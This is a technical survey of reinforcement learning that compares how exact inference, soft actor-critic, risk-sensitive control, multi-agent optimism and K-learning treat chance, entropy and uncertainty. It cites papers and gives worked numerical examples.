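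Raising τ does not solve the problem either. The policy from exact inference is random, and its probability of taking the lottery depends on the difference in value between the two options, divided by τ. At τ = 1 it takes the lottery 99% of the time. As τ rises, the lottery's value falls towards 1, but the agent's choices also become more random. The agent is most likely to choose the sure 3 when τ is about 7.4, and even then it does so only 54% of the time. The soft Bellman backup values the lottery at 1, so the agent chooses the sure 3 in 88% of cases at τ = 1 and almost always when τ is small.

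Nor does experience help, because the agent already knows the odds and the uncertainty it overvalues is aleatoric.

### Belief in control over luck

One explanation of the error uses Bayes' rule. Subtracting 10 from every payoff leaves none of them positive. The sure option then counts as "optimal" with probability exp(−7), or about 0.0009, and the lottery with probability just over 0.1. Given only that the run was optimal, the lottery is about 110 times as likely as the sure option to have been chosen. This is a correct inference about a past choice but a poor guide to making one, just as the fact that most jackpot winners bought a ticket is a poor reason to buy one. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) uses the term optimistic inference for this problem, in which conditioning on the goal favours runs where chance events bring the goal about, even when those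 runs are unlikely under the agent's actual control.

Levine gives a second explanation, in terms of control. When the planner conditions on success, it changes the probabilities of the next states as well as those of the actions. In the lottery at τ = 1, the probability of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.9996. The planner behaves as if the agent could also choose the outcomes of chance events, subject to a KL penalty for departing from the true odds. The penalty for treating a win as certain is τ log(1/p), where p is the true probability of winning. For a one-in-ten chance at τ = 1, this is only 2.30, so the value can't fall below 10 − 2.30, however bad the losing state is. For a one-in-a-million chance, the penalty is still only 13.8, so such a chance of winning 20 would be worth at least 6.2.

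An agent that counts on luck may act less boldly than a risk-neutral one. Suppose a vehicle is a distance x off course. The agent shifts it by u, then random noise shifts it again, and the agent's penalty is u² plus the square of the final distance from the course. A risk-neutral agent corrects half of the error regardless of the noise. Under exponential weighting at τ = 1, the agent corrects only a quarter of the error when the noise has variance 1 and a tenth when it has variance 4, because it plans as if the noise will reduce the remaining error. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formulas for problems of this kind, in which a risk-sensitive controller depends on the variance of the noise and a risk-neutral one does not.

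Inference need not have this flaw. Levine corrects it by holding the world's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change, which produces the soft Bellman backup used in soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm. Tolpin instead treats the whole policy as the unknown and gives each policy a weight of exp(expected return). This avoids the flaw because it averages over luck before taking the exponential, whereas exact inference with optimality variables takes the exponential of each outcome's return and then averages. Tolpin's method and the soft Bellman backup give the same probabilities in a single choice, but they differ in the example with waiting, where Tolpin's agent waits 27% of the time regardless of the chance that it will face the choice again.

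The effect of assuming success also depends on how one defines success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) contrasts exponential weighting with conditioning on a definite success at the end of a run. If an agent has been choosing at random and success means a payoff of at least 3, the sure option always succeeds and the lottery succeeds one time in ten. The new policy therefore takes the sure option 91% of the time. If success means at least 5, the new policy always takes the lottery, so the threshold determines how much risk the agent takes. For a task that one can only pass or fail, the method favours actions in proportion to their chance of passing.

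### One temperature for the agent and one for the world

The flaw comes from using one temperature for two different things. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, separate them. They consider an agent that makes a move, after which the world makes a move, and they begin with default probabilities for both. The agent may change either set of probabilities to raise its expected utility, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence from the defaults. Solving for the world's move first and then for the agent's gives

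Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ_world log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)/τ_world)

V(s) = τ_agent log Σ p₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ_agent)

Here p₀ is the default policy, such as a uniform one. τ_agent is the strength of the entropy bonus, or more generally of the penalty for departing from the default policy. τ_world is the temperature of the exponential weighting over outcomes. The table applies several combinations to the choice between the lottery and the sure 3.

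| Kind of planning | τ_agent | τ_world | Value of the lottery | Agent takes the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | near 0 | infinite | 1.00 | never |
| Soft | 1 | infinite | 1.00 | 12% of the time |
| Exact inference | 1 | 1 | 7.70 | 99% of the time |
| Risk-seeking | near 0 | 1 | 7.70 | always |
| Risk-averse | near 0 | −1 | 0.11 | never |
| Robust | near 0 | just below 0 | 0.00 | never |

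Ortega and Braun interpret τ_agent as a measure of the resources that thinking uses. Changing a probability distribution in a physical system takes work, as compressing a gas does, so an agent with limited resources stays close to its default behaviour. With a positive τ_world, the agent treats the world's move as if it were the agent's own. With a negative τ_world, it treats the world as the imaginary opponent in the risk-averse dual formula, and this opponent becomes perfectly rational as τ_world approaches 0 from below. Only τ_world determines the agent's attitude to chance. The soft agent sometimes takes the lottery because it acts randomly, but it values the lottery at exactly 1.

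*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of inference that researchers have used for planning. One kind finds the single most probable run. At τ = 1 that is the run in which the agent takes the lottery and wins, so the losing outcome is ignored. Another kind finds the best sequence of actions fixed in advance. The paper shows that these older kinds are adequate only in worlds with little chance. Its own alternative finds the policy with the highest exponential utility, which corresponds to the risk-seeking row of the table and becomes risk-neutral only as τ_world goes to infinity. Choosing a better kind of inference therefore doesn't remove the risk-seeking unless the temperature also changes.

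Ito and Kashima's paper shows what exact inference optimises when the world contains chance, which previous work had left unclear. They start from a well-known way to obtain the soft policy, which is to choose the policy whose runs are closest, in KL divergence, to the runs that inference predicts given success. They replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL and has one adjustable number, the order. They prove that the order sets τ_world, while τ_agent stays at 1. Changing the order moves the agent smoothly from risk-averse through soft to risk-seeking planning. As τ_world falls towards 1, the policy converges to that of exact inference, which therefore maximises a risk-seeking exponential utility of the reward plus the bonus for randomness.

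Ito and Kashima also tested the effect of τ_world on a standard pendulum task, training policies on a pendulum of length 1 and running them without retraining on lengths 1.25 and 1.5. At τ_world = −50, which is mildly risk-averse, the distribution of costs barely changed. The soft policy incurred high costs more often on the longest pendulum, and more risk-seeking policies coped worse with the change. This evidence is limited because they tested only one selected policy for each setting. Training failed when τ_world was between about −33 and 33, because the exponentials became numerically unstable. The value of 1 that exact inference implies was therefore far outside the range they could test.

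Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, extend the two-temperature scheme to many-step runs and show that ordinary, soft and risk-sensitive control are all special cases. Exact inference is the case where the two temperatures are equal and positive. They also study repeating the procedure, with each round's policy as the default for the next. Starting from an even choice with both temperatures at 1, exact inference takes the lottery 99.1% of the time after one round and 99.99% after two. Soft planning takes it 11.9% of the time after one round and 1.8% after two. Bhole and colleagues prove that the repeated soft procedure never makes the ordinary objective worse, and that the repeated two-temperature procedure has the same guarantee for the risk-sensitive objective. Repetition therefore removes the randomness that τ_agent adds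 but not the attitude to luck that τ_world sets.

Their paper also relates the choice between soft planning and exact inference to the direction of a KL divergence. The soft policy minimises the divergence of its own runs from the runs that inference predicts given success. This divergence averages over the runs the policy actually produces, including the losses. Minimising the reverse divergence gives the policy of exact inference. That divergence averages over the successful runs, so the agent learns to repeat what it did in them, regardless of how often the same actions fail.

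### Why anyone would use the risk-seeking version

Equal temperatures make planning much easier. If τ is the common temperature and z(s) = exp(V(s)/τ), the two equations combine into one:

z(s) = Σ p₀(a | s) exp(r(s, a)/τ) Σ P(s′ | s, a) z(s′)

This equation contains no maximum and no logarithm, so it is linear in z, which makes it far easier to solve than the Bellman equation. Bhole and colleagues describe two further benefits. One can estimate z by simulating the default policy many times and averaging exp(total reward/τ), without working backwards through the states. One can also combine the solutions for separate goals into a solution for a mixture of them. They show that all these properties require the two temperatures to be equal, which makes the resulting policy risk-seeking in a world with chance.

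Bert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov introduced methods of this kind, known as linearly solvable control, in the mid-2000s. In Todorov's formulation, the agent chooses the probabilities of the next states directly and incurs a KL penalty for changing them from what they would be without control. Such an agent is right to believe that it controls the next state. Ito and Kashima point out that real systems do not generally allow such complete control, and show that in a deterministic world, planning with an entropy bonus is linearly solvable without assuming it.

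Simulation can give poor estimates when rare outcomes dominate the average. Ten simulated plays of the lottery contain no win about 35% of the time, and the estimated value is then 0 instead of 7.70. An agent that plans by simulation may therefore miss the outcomes that its objective overvalues, so the risk it takes can depend on how many runs it simulates.

### Optimism about teammates

When several agents learn together, each is uncertain about what the others will do, and this uncertainty comes from neither its own choice nor luck. Suppose two agents share all rewards and each chooses A or B. They get 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B, and −10 if they choose differently. Early in training, each chooses A 30% of the time. For either agent, A is then worth −4 on average and B is worth 0.5, so two risk-neutral learners both move towards B and end up with 5. Researchers call this relative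 overgeneralisation, where agents reject the best joint plan because it goes badly with a partner that has not yet learned it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem with risk-seeking over the teammates' actions. They define the optimistic value of the agents' current policies as the best return the team could get by changing its action probabilities, minus a penalty for the change. With a KL penalty, the dual formula turns this into

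V(s) = τ log E[exp(Q(s, a)/τ)]

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here a stands for the actions of all the agents, and the average in the first line is over their current policies. This is a soft Bellman backup with the current policies as the default. The second line takes an ordinary average over next states, so the definition involves no optimism about luck. To score one of its own actions, each agent averages exp(Q/τ) over what its teammates might do, where τ is the temperature of the exponential weighting. In the example at τ = 5, the certainty equivalent is 4.19 for A and 3.32 for B. Both agents now move towards A and end up with 10.

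Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea in a small grid world, where two agents each move around a ring of four positions and receive a reward that depends on both positions. The best joint position is (2, 2), but an agent there incurs a penalty of 10 if its partner moves to a neighbouring position. At (4, 4) the reward is lower and mistakes matter less. The risk-neutral agents spent most of their time at (4, 4) and the optimistic ones at (2, 2). The agents had exact values, so the test shows the effect of the objective without the difficulty of learning from samples.

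In the second test, two agents had to learn from samples how to keep a ball centred on a table they controlled jointly. The results table gives the final return over ten random seeds. Hysteretic Q-learning is an older method that produces optimism by reacting less strongly to bad results than to good ones.

| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, τ = 25 | 169.2 | 1.6 |
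| Optimistic, τ = 100 | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| Optimistic, τ ≈ 333 | 168.1 | 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Independent Q-learning | 167.1 | 4.1 |

The ranking follows the degree of optimism, but the differences are small. The best setting beats independent Q-learning by 2.1 points, or 1.3%, which is only about one and a half standard errors with ten seeds. Consistency improves more, with the standard deviation falling by more than half.

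Optimism of this kind is justified when the teammates will eventually do what the agent hopes. They must want the same outcome, which the shared reward ensures, and they must be learning. If the partner in the example kept choosing A 30% of the time forever, the optimistic agent would choose A and get −4 on average instead of 0.5. To the agent, a partner with fixed habits is another source of chance. If the partner does learn, the premium disappears once both agents always choose A, because there is no uncertainty left about their actions and the optimistic value equals the true one. Zhang and colleagues prove this equality for all policies without randomness. They also prove that such policies are stationary points of the optimistic objective exactly when they are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Both agents choosing B is also a Nash equilibrium,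 so optimism makes the better outcome more likely but does not guarantee it.

The method also depends on the world being deterministic, which Zhang and colleagues assume when they derive the learning rule that each agent applies to its own experience. The rule averages exponentials over whatever follows the agent's action, which in a deterministic world varies only with the teammates' choices. If the world involved chance, the average would also include lucky and unlucky next states, and the agents would become optimistic about luck as well as about each other.

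## Soft actor-critic: an entropy bonus with the world's chances held fixed

Exact inference overvalues the lottery because it adjusts the odds of winning along with the agent's actions. The correction adjusts only the actions. Levine derives it from variational inference, a statistical method that replaces a distribution that is hard to work with by the closest member of a simpler family.

### From log E[exp V] back to E[V]

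The awkward distribution is the one that exact inference predicts for runs, given success. The simpler family contains the runs that the agent could actually produce, in which every next state follows its true probability and only the policy π varies. The planner looks for the policy whose runs are closest in KL divergence to the predicted ones. This divergence is the average of log q(run) − log p(run | success), where q gives the probabilities under the policy. Both terms contain log P(s′ | s, a) for every step, so those parts cancel. Apart from constants, minimising the rest is the same as maximising

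E[Σ r(s, a) − τ log π(a | s)]

The average of −log π(a | s) is the policy's entropy in state s. The planner therefore maximises reward plus τ times entropy, so τ is now the strength of an entropy bonus.

Levine solves this backwards from the last step. The agent can't change how likely each next state is, so the values of the next states enter as an ordinary average, and the result is the soft Bellman backup:

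Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

In the dual formula, fixing the beliefs about the next state at P makes the KL penalty zero and replaces τ log E[exp(V/τ)] with E[V].

Suppose τ = 1 and the agent starts out equally likely to choose the lottery or the sure 3. The decision is then worth 7.01 under exact inference and 2.43 under the corrected method. The gap of 4.58 is the KL divergence between the two methods' distributions over runs. The corrected method is therefore a poor statistical approximation, but nearly all the runs under exact inference are lottery wins, and no policy could win that often without controlling the lottery.

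The cancellation also means the agent no longer needs a model of the world, because a single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of an ordinary average but not of the logarithm of an average of exponentials.

### The algorithm and what it rewards

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, built a learning algorithm on this objective for tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the torque of a robot's joints. One neural network, the critic, estimates Q. Another, the actor, represents the policy, typically as a bell curve over actions whose centre and width depend on the state. For each step in its stored experience, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), where

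V(s′) = E[Q(s′, a′) − τ log π(a′ | s′)]

and the average is over the actor's choice of a′. It then moves the actor towards the policy proportional to exp(Q/τ). Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions and exact calculations, alternating these two updates converges to the best policy available under the objective. SAC itself approximates both updates.

SAC averages over next states, so it does not favour actions for their chance of a lucky outcome. But the average includes future entropy bonuses as well as rewards, so SAC assigns higher values to states in which it will be able to act randomly. With continuous actions, entropy has no lower limit. If actions range from −1 to 1, a policy that is uniform over the whole range has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. A policy that is uniform over the middle tenth has an entropy of log 0.2, or −1.61, and one that always takes exactly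 the same action has an entropy of minus infinity. At τ = 1, restricting actions to a tenth of the range therefore reduces the entropy bonus by 2.30, which lowers the objective as much as losing 2.30 of reward.

### Protection against an adversary

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this price for precision buys a kind of caution. Their first theorem concerns an adversary who sees the agent's policy, but not its next action, and then changes the rewards. In a single choice at τ = 1, the adversary may replace r with any r̃ for which

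log Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε

where ε is the adversary's budget. For a suitable budget, the worst average reward that the adversary can impose on a policy equals the policy's original reward plus its entropy. Any other budget shifts this by the same constant for every policy, so the maximum-entropy policy is always the one with the best worst case.

The paper's example has two arms with rewards of 2 and 1. The maximum-entropy policy picks the first arm 73% of the time. At worst, an adversary with a budget of 1 can make both arms' rewards 1.31. If the agent always picked the first arm, the adversary could use the whole budget to lower that arm's reward to 1.

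*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse. For any set of possible reward functions, there is some reward for which maximum-entropy training gives a policy with the best worst case over the set. That reward is the logarithm of the policy, so a designer must find the policy before writing down the reward.

In Eysenbach and Levine's second theorem, the adversary may change the dynamics from P to P̃. The size of a change at each state is the logarithm of P(s′ | s, a)/P̃(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions and next states. The adversary may choose any dynamics that keep the total over a run of T steps, averaged over the runs the agent produces in training, within a budget. Making a common transition rare adds a lot to this total. In a one-dimensional example with normally distributed noise, the adversary may double the noise variance and shift each next state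 by β, as long as β²/2 plus a constant stays within the budget.

The guarantee holds only if the designer trains the agent on a different reward from the one that is to be protected. If r is the reward that matters, which must be positive, the training reward is

(1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a)

where H is the entropy of the next state. Maximum-entropy training on this reward maximises a lower bound on what the agent earns from r, including its entropy bonus, under the worst permitted dynamics. The logarithm is concave, so it makes the agent risk-averse about r. The second term rewards the agent for entering states where the world is unpredictable, since an adversary finds those harder to exploit. It requires knowledge of the dynamics unless the noise is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine state explicitly that maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to the reward it trains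 on.

They also note that their set of permitted changes differs from the standard sets in robust control, and that the agent may not be robust to the standard ones. For discrete actions, they show that the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, which suggests that a larger entropy bonus gives more protection. But the measure of change is not zero for unchanged dynamics. In a deterministic world with n actions, unchanged dynamics score log n per step, which is the most entropy a policy can have. A budget no larger than the policy's entropy therefore permits no change in such a world.

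The experiments give more direct support. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. An agent trained without an entropy bonus always used one route and almost always hit the obstacle, while SAC used many routes, some of which still worked. In a task where a robot inserts a peg in a hole, they searched for the worst shift of the hole. Both agents coped with small shifts, only SAC coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones. When they moved the puck partway through a run, only the agent with the largest entropy bonus coped with the larger moves.

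### Keeping away from a cliff

In these tests, an agent is robust if it still earns its reward. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, ask instead whether the agent stays out of states it must never enter. They call a state viable if the agent can avoid failure forever from there, and an action viable if it leads to a viable state. If a policy takes only viable actions, its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there. An agent rewarded for entropy should therefore avoid states where few viable actions remain.

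The first test is a grid world with a cliff on three squares in the middle of the bottom row. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, can move in four directions, and loses 1 for each step until it reaches the right-hand column. In one version, a fence blocks every move into the cliff. The agent then has three actions instead of four on a square next to the cliff, so the maximum entropy there is 1.10 instead of 1.39. It loses up to 0.86τ in bonuses by walking along the edge past all three cliff squares, while going one row higher adds a step and so loses 1. At low τ the agent's most likely path stays close to the cliff, and as τ rises the path moves away from it. The agent cannot fall in this version, so it avoids the edge only because it has fewer actions there.

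In most environments nothing blocks dangerous actions, so the designer has to penalise failure. A maximum-entropy policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the probability of each dangerous action arbitrarily small, and that above some finite penalty the agent's most likely action is always safe.

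The penalty needed depends on τ. In the version without a fence, an agent that falls stays in the cliff permanently, but all four actions remain available and it keeps collecting the full bonus. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, those future bonuses have a discounted total of 27.7τ. If a designer raises τ to make the agent more cautious without changing the penalty, the agent eventually becomes less safe.

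Massiani and colleagues then trained SAC on two simulated machines. The first is a pendulum that starts upright and earns more reward the closer it leans to 40 degrees, an angle from which its motor is too weak to recover. It fails if it tips past 90 degrees. The second is a one-legged hopping robot, which fails if it loses its posture. The agents trained without outside disturbances. In the tests, each agent took its most likely action, and the experimenters added random noise of up to a given size. The table shows the share of test runs without failure, averaged over 25 training runs for each τ.

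| τ | Pendulum, noise up to 1.0 | Pendulum, noise up to 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Higher temperatures helped a lot, though not every increase helped, and results for the hopper varied widely between training runs. The safer agents earned less reward. The pendulum stood closer to upright than was best for its reward, and the hopper moved more slowly. At high τ, some hoppers learned to stand still and collected only the reward for staying healthy.

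Because the agents took their most likely actions, their caution, unlike that of the robot with the puck, does not depend on having many routes available. Massiani and colleagues offer the argument about viable actions as an explanation, but they do not prove that their agents resist action noise, and they leave a formal account to later work.

### Choosing a certain loss

A hopper that stands still has given up its task in exchange for freedom of action. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show that the same exchange can lead an agent into failure. In their toy example, the agent's first action takes it to a good state or a bad one, and each corresponds to half of the range from −1 to 1. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state every action earns −1. With τ = 1 and a discount factor of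 0.99, the values of the two choices are

Good: 0.99 × log(0.2 × exp(1) + 1.8 × exp(−20)) = −0.603

Bad: 0.99 × log(2 × exp(−1)) = −0.304

Under the maximum-entropy objective, the bad state is worth more than the good one. In the good state, the agent earns 1 but has to confine its next action to a tenth of the range, so its entropy is −1.61. In the bad state, it loses 1 but can take any action, so its entropy is 0.69. The difference of 2.30 in entropy outweighs the difference of 2 in reward, and the ideal maximum-entropy policy goes to the bad state 57% of the time. SAC did worse when Zhang, Chang and Gao trained it. Its bell-shaped policy settled in the half of the action range that leads to the bad state, so almost every run ended in a loss. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

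Chance plays almost no part in this behaviour, although it resembles recklessness. In the good state, the ideal policy takes an action with a penalty of 20 less than once in a hundred million tries, so the choice is between a nearly certain gain and a certain loss. SAC does not seek risk here. If the bad state gave a reward of 99 or −101 on a coin flip instead of a sure −1, its average reward would be the same and SAC would value it exactly as before. An agent with risk-seeking exponential utility at τ = 1 would value the flip at 98.3. If the strip of good actions became narrower, SAC would value the good state less, while an agent that cared only about its rewards, whatever its attitude to risk, would aim more carefully and value the state as before.

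Without discounting, SAC prefers the good state whenever the temperature τ is below 0.87, because the entropy bonus it gives up is then less than 2. Lowering τ therefore fixes this problem in SAC, whereas under exact inference it makes the lottery more attractive.

The toy example agrees with Eysenbach and Levine's first theorem. The smallest budget that lets the adversary leave the rewards unchanged is log 2 here. With this budget, when the agent is in the good state, the adversary can lower the reward on the narrow strip from 1 to −1.30 by raising it on actions the agent never takes. In the bad state, where the agent spreads its actions evenly, the adversary can't bring the average reward below −1. The bad state therefore has the better worst case, but SAC is guarding against an adversary that isn't present in this example.

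In both the cliff and the toy example, the entropy bonus pushes the agent towards states where it has more options. The agent has fewer options beside the fenced cliff, so the bonus keeps it away from danger. In the toy example, failure leaves more options than the good route does, so the bonus pushes the agent towards failure. The same happens at Massiani and colleagues' unfenced cliff when the penalty is too small relative to the temperature, because an agent that has fallen is free to act at random.

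### How bad the trap can be

*VIREL* (Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) had earlier given an example with discrete actions. One action earns 1 and leaves the agent no further choices. The other earns 0 and leads to a state with k actions that also earn 0. With τ = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and k = 10, the maximum-entropy policy takes the second action 78% of the time. Removing the randomness after training would make the result worse, because an agent that always took its most likely action would take the second action every time.

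Zhang, Chang and Gao prove a much more general result, which covers any problem with continuous actions, any state in it, and any rule for acting in that state, however bad. They insert an extra state before each of the states that can follow. In the extra state, some actions lead on as before and the rest end the run. By adjusting the share of actions in each group and the reward for ending, they can make the chosen rule the maximum-entropy optimum in the original state. The policy that maximises reward alone stays the same, and so does behaviour in every other original state. By doing this throughout the problem, they can make the maximum-entropy agent behave like the worst possible agent. More training or better exploration would not help, because a perfect learner would converge to this policy.

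The theorem shows that such problems exist, not that they are common, and it lets the designer of the problem choose the traps. The toy example suggests when to expect them. If only a fraction f of the actions is acceptable on the good route and all actions are equally good elsewhere, the agent will give up as much as τ log(1/f) in reward to avoid this restriction. This is 2.3τ for one control that must stay within a tenth of its range (f = 1/10), and 9.2τ for four such controls. Tasks that require precise use of many controls at once should therefore be the most vulnerable.

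Flying a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is such a task. Zhang, Chang and Gao trained SAC at τ = 0.2 to fly one along a simple path. SAC learned quickly when the agent controlled only total thrust and forward tilt, but when the agent had to set the speeds of all four rotors, SAC always failed and PPO succeeded. PPO also did better than SAC at steering a fast vehicle along a curve and at controlling a four-legged robot.

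To find out why, they trained a second critic on the same experience without the entropy bonus. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave its path, this plain critic gave its highest values to a small set of actions that braked and steered back, and PPO did the same. SAC's own critic gave high values to a broad region of other actions, and SAC steered further off course. At a similar moment in flight, SAC used too little thrust to stay up.

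SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so the comparison alone would be weak evidence. A better test is a version of SAC that uses the plain critic wherever the two critics disagree strongly. This version mostly corrected SAC's behaviour in both the vehicle and the quadrotor. Adjusting τ automatically during training, which applies one temperature to all states, helped in some of the difficult tasks but did not make SAC outperform PPO.

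The same distortion helped on other tasks. SAC beat PPO on the hopper, on balancing a two-link arm, and on moving around a wall. At one point in training the hopper leaned far forward, although the plain critic gave steadier poses higher values, and the lean led to a better gait. Zhang, Chang and Gao call the move risky. It was bold, but SAC chose it because of the entropy bonus, not because it overvalued a lucky outcome.

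### Entropy as a reward and as a regulariser

SAC uses entropy in two places. The critic adds it to the value of future states, where it works like any other reward. The actor's update also includes it, where it only keeps the current choice from becoming too narrow. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) separates these roles with two variants of SAC. SACLite removes entropy from the critic and keeps it in the actor's update. SACZero keeps it in both but subtracts entropy's running average from the critic's bonus.

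One reason to remove the bonus is that the agent collects it only until a run ends, which can give it a reason to prolong the run. Yu and colleagues demonstrate this on a chain of five positions. Each step carries a penalty of 0.05, and the run ends when the agent reaches the far end, but only a tenth of its action range moves it in that direction. At τ = 0.2, an agent that acts at random earns a bonus of 0.14 per step, so it gains a net 0.09 for each step it stays in the chain. SAC with a fixed τ almost never reached the end, while both variants did. Tolpin's waiting agent showed the same preference for longer runs. With continuous actions, the preference can also reverse. Once the policy is narrow enough for its entropy to be negative, the bonus becomes a penalty on every step, and the agent may end a run too early.

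A less artificial case is a two-legged robot that earns reward for walking forward and loses 100 if it falls. In one SAC run, the robot learned to do the splits and stay there until time ran out, collecting entropy bonuses. It was still doing this after two million training steps, long after a lower τ had made the bonus very small. With both variants, the robot quickly stopped doing this.

Across a large set of simulated tasks, Yu and colleagues found that SACLite usually matched SAC and sometimes did much better. The two performed about equally on four standard walking and running tasks, and on eight tasks from another collection, SACLite did much better on three and nearly the same on the rest. In six navigation tasks with a limit on safety violations, both variants were within the limit by the end of training. SAC still exceeded it on the two tasks that involved pushing an object.

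SACLite also kept some of the robustness that Eysenbach and Levine had found. In a navigation task with an obstacle that appeared only after training, SACLite had an average return of 9.68 and SAC 9.46. A perfect run without the obstacle earns about 10.3. SACLite also did well against adversarial rewards of the kind in Eysenbach and Levine's first theorem. Randomness in the policy appears to be enough for these benefits, even if the agent does not plan to be random later.

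In Zhang, Chang and Gao's toy example, SACLite's rule would remove the trap. The critic would value the good state at almost exactly 1 and the bad one at −1. At τ = 1, the ideal policy under this rule would choose the good state 88% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, because of ordinary randomness in the first choice.

The same change would remove part of the caution that Massiani and colleagues found. Next to the fenced cliff, an agent whose critic ignored entropy would have no reason to avoid losing an option. Without the fence, it would still have some reason to keep its distance, because the critic evaluates the policy the agent follows, including the random steps that sometimes carry it over the edge. Yu and colleagues' robustness tests used a new obstacle and altered rewards, not stronger action noise, so they do not show how much of the protection in the pendulum and hopper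 tests would remain.

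## K-learning: a risk-seeking utility over what the agent does not know

Unlike SAC's entropy bonus, which only keeps the agent's choices varied, K-learning (the K stands for knowledge) gives the agent a reason to prefer actions it knows little about. In *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, O'Donoghue (2021) gives the agent a risk-seeking exponential utility and applies it only to the agent's epistemic uncertainty about the value of each action. He derives a bonus for unfamiliar actions, a soft Bellman backup and a stochastic policy from this one assumption, and proves that the resulting algorithm has low regret.

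### Why the utility has to be exponential

The Bellman equation can add the immediate reward to the value of what follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Certainty equivalents do not usually add up. With the utility x², a coin flip that pays 10 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of 7.07, but two independent flips together have one of 12.25, which is less than twice 7.07. With exponential utility at τ = 5, the certainty equivalent is 7.17 for one flip and 14.34 for two. O'Donoghue points out that exponential utility is the only kind for which the certainty equivalents of independent payoffs always add up (linear utility is its limiting case). An agent with another convex utility would also favour uncertain payoffs, but it could not plan one step at a time.

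Suppose an agent has normally distributed beliefs about the average rewards of two options. The familiar option has mean 0.6 and standard deviation σ = 0.05, and the unfamiliar one has mean 0.4 and σ = 0.4. The certainty equivalent of each is its mean plus σ²/(2τ). K-learning then follows a Boltzmann policy, choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(certainty equivalent/τ).

| τ | Value of familiar option | Value of unfamiliar option | Agent picks unfamiliar option | Same, without the bonus |
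|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 99.7% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 72% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 47% | 45% |

In K-learning, τ sets the strength of both the exponential weighting over beliefs and the entropy bonus. Lowering it makes the agent less random and more attracted to the unfamiliar option. Without the term σ²/(2τ), lowering τ would only make the agent favour the familiar option more consistently.

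### The backup, term by term

In a problem with many steps, the agent would need the certainty equivalent of each action's true long-run value, which is hard to compute. O'Donoghue replaces it with an upper bound, the K-value:

K(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + (σ² + (L − l)²)/(2τn) + Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) τ log Σ exp(K(s′, a′)/τ)

Here r̄ and P̄ are the average reward and transition probabilities under the agent's current beliefs. A run lasts L steps, and the agent is at step l. n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s at this step (or 1 if it never has), and σ is now the noise level of the rewards.

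The fraction in the middle is the exploration bonus. Its σ² term covers uncertainty about the reward, and its (L − l)² term covers uncertainty about where the action leads, which matters more when many steps remain. Noisier rewards raise the bonus because the agent needs more visits to learn their average, but the bonus still falls towards zero as n grows.

The last term is a soft Bellman backup, which O'Donoghue derives differently from Levine. The agent will want the best action in the next state but doesn't yet know which one that is. The largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, so the certainty equivalent of the best action's value is at most the log-sum-exp of the separate certainty equivalents. The average over next states stays an ordinary average, so the agent does not overvalue a lottery whose odds it knows. This term also carries the bonus back to earlier states,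 so an agent can head for a region many steps away because it has never been there. Researchers call this deep exploration.

### A temperature that falls with experience

The guarantee depends on the choice of τ. For a bandit with A arms, O'Donoghue (2018), in an earlier version of the paper, gives the schedule

τ = √(σ²A(1 + log t)/(4t log A))

where t is the number of pulls so far. With two arms and σ = 1, it gives the following bonuses for an arm that has had half of all pulls and for one that has had only ten.

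| Pulls so far | τ | Risk-seeking coefficient 1/2τ | Bonus, half of all pulls | Bonus, ten pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 18 | 0.0037 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0033 | 153 | 0.0003 | 15 |

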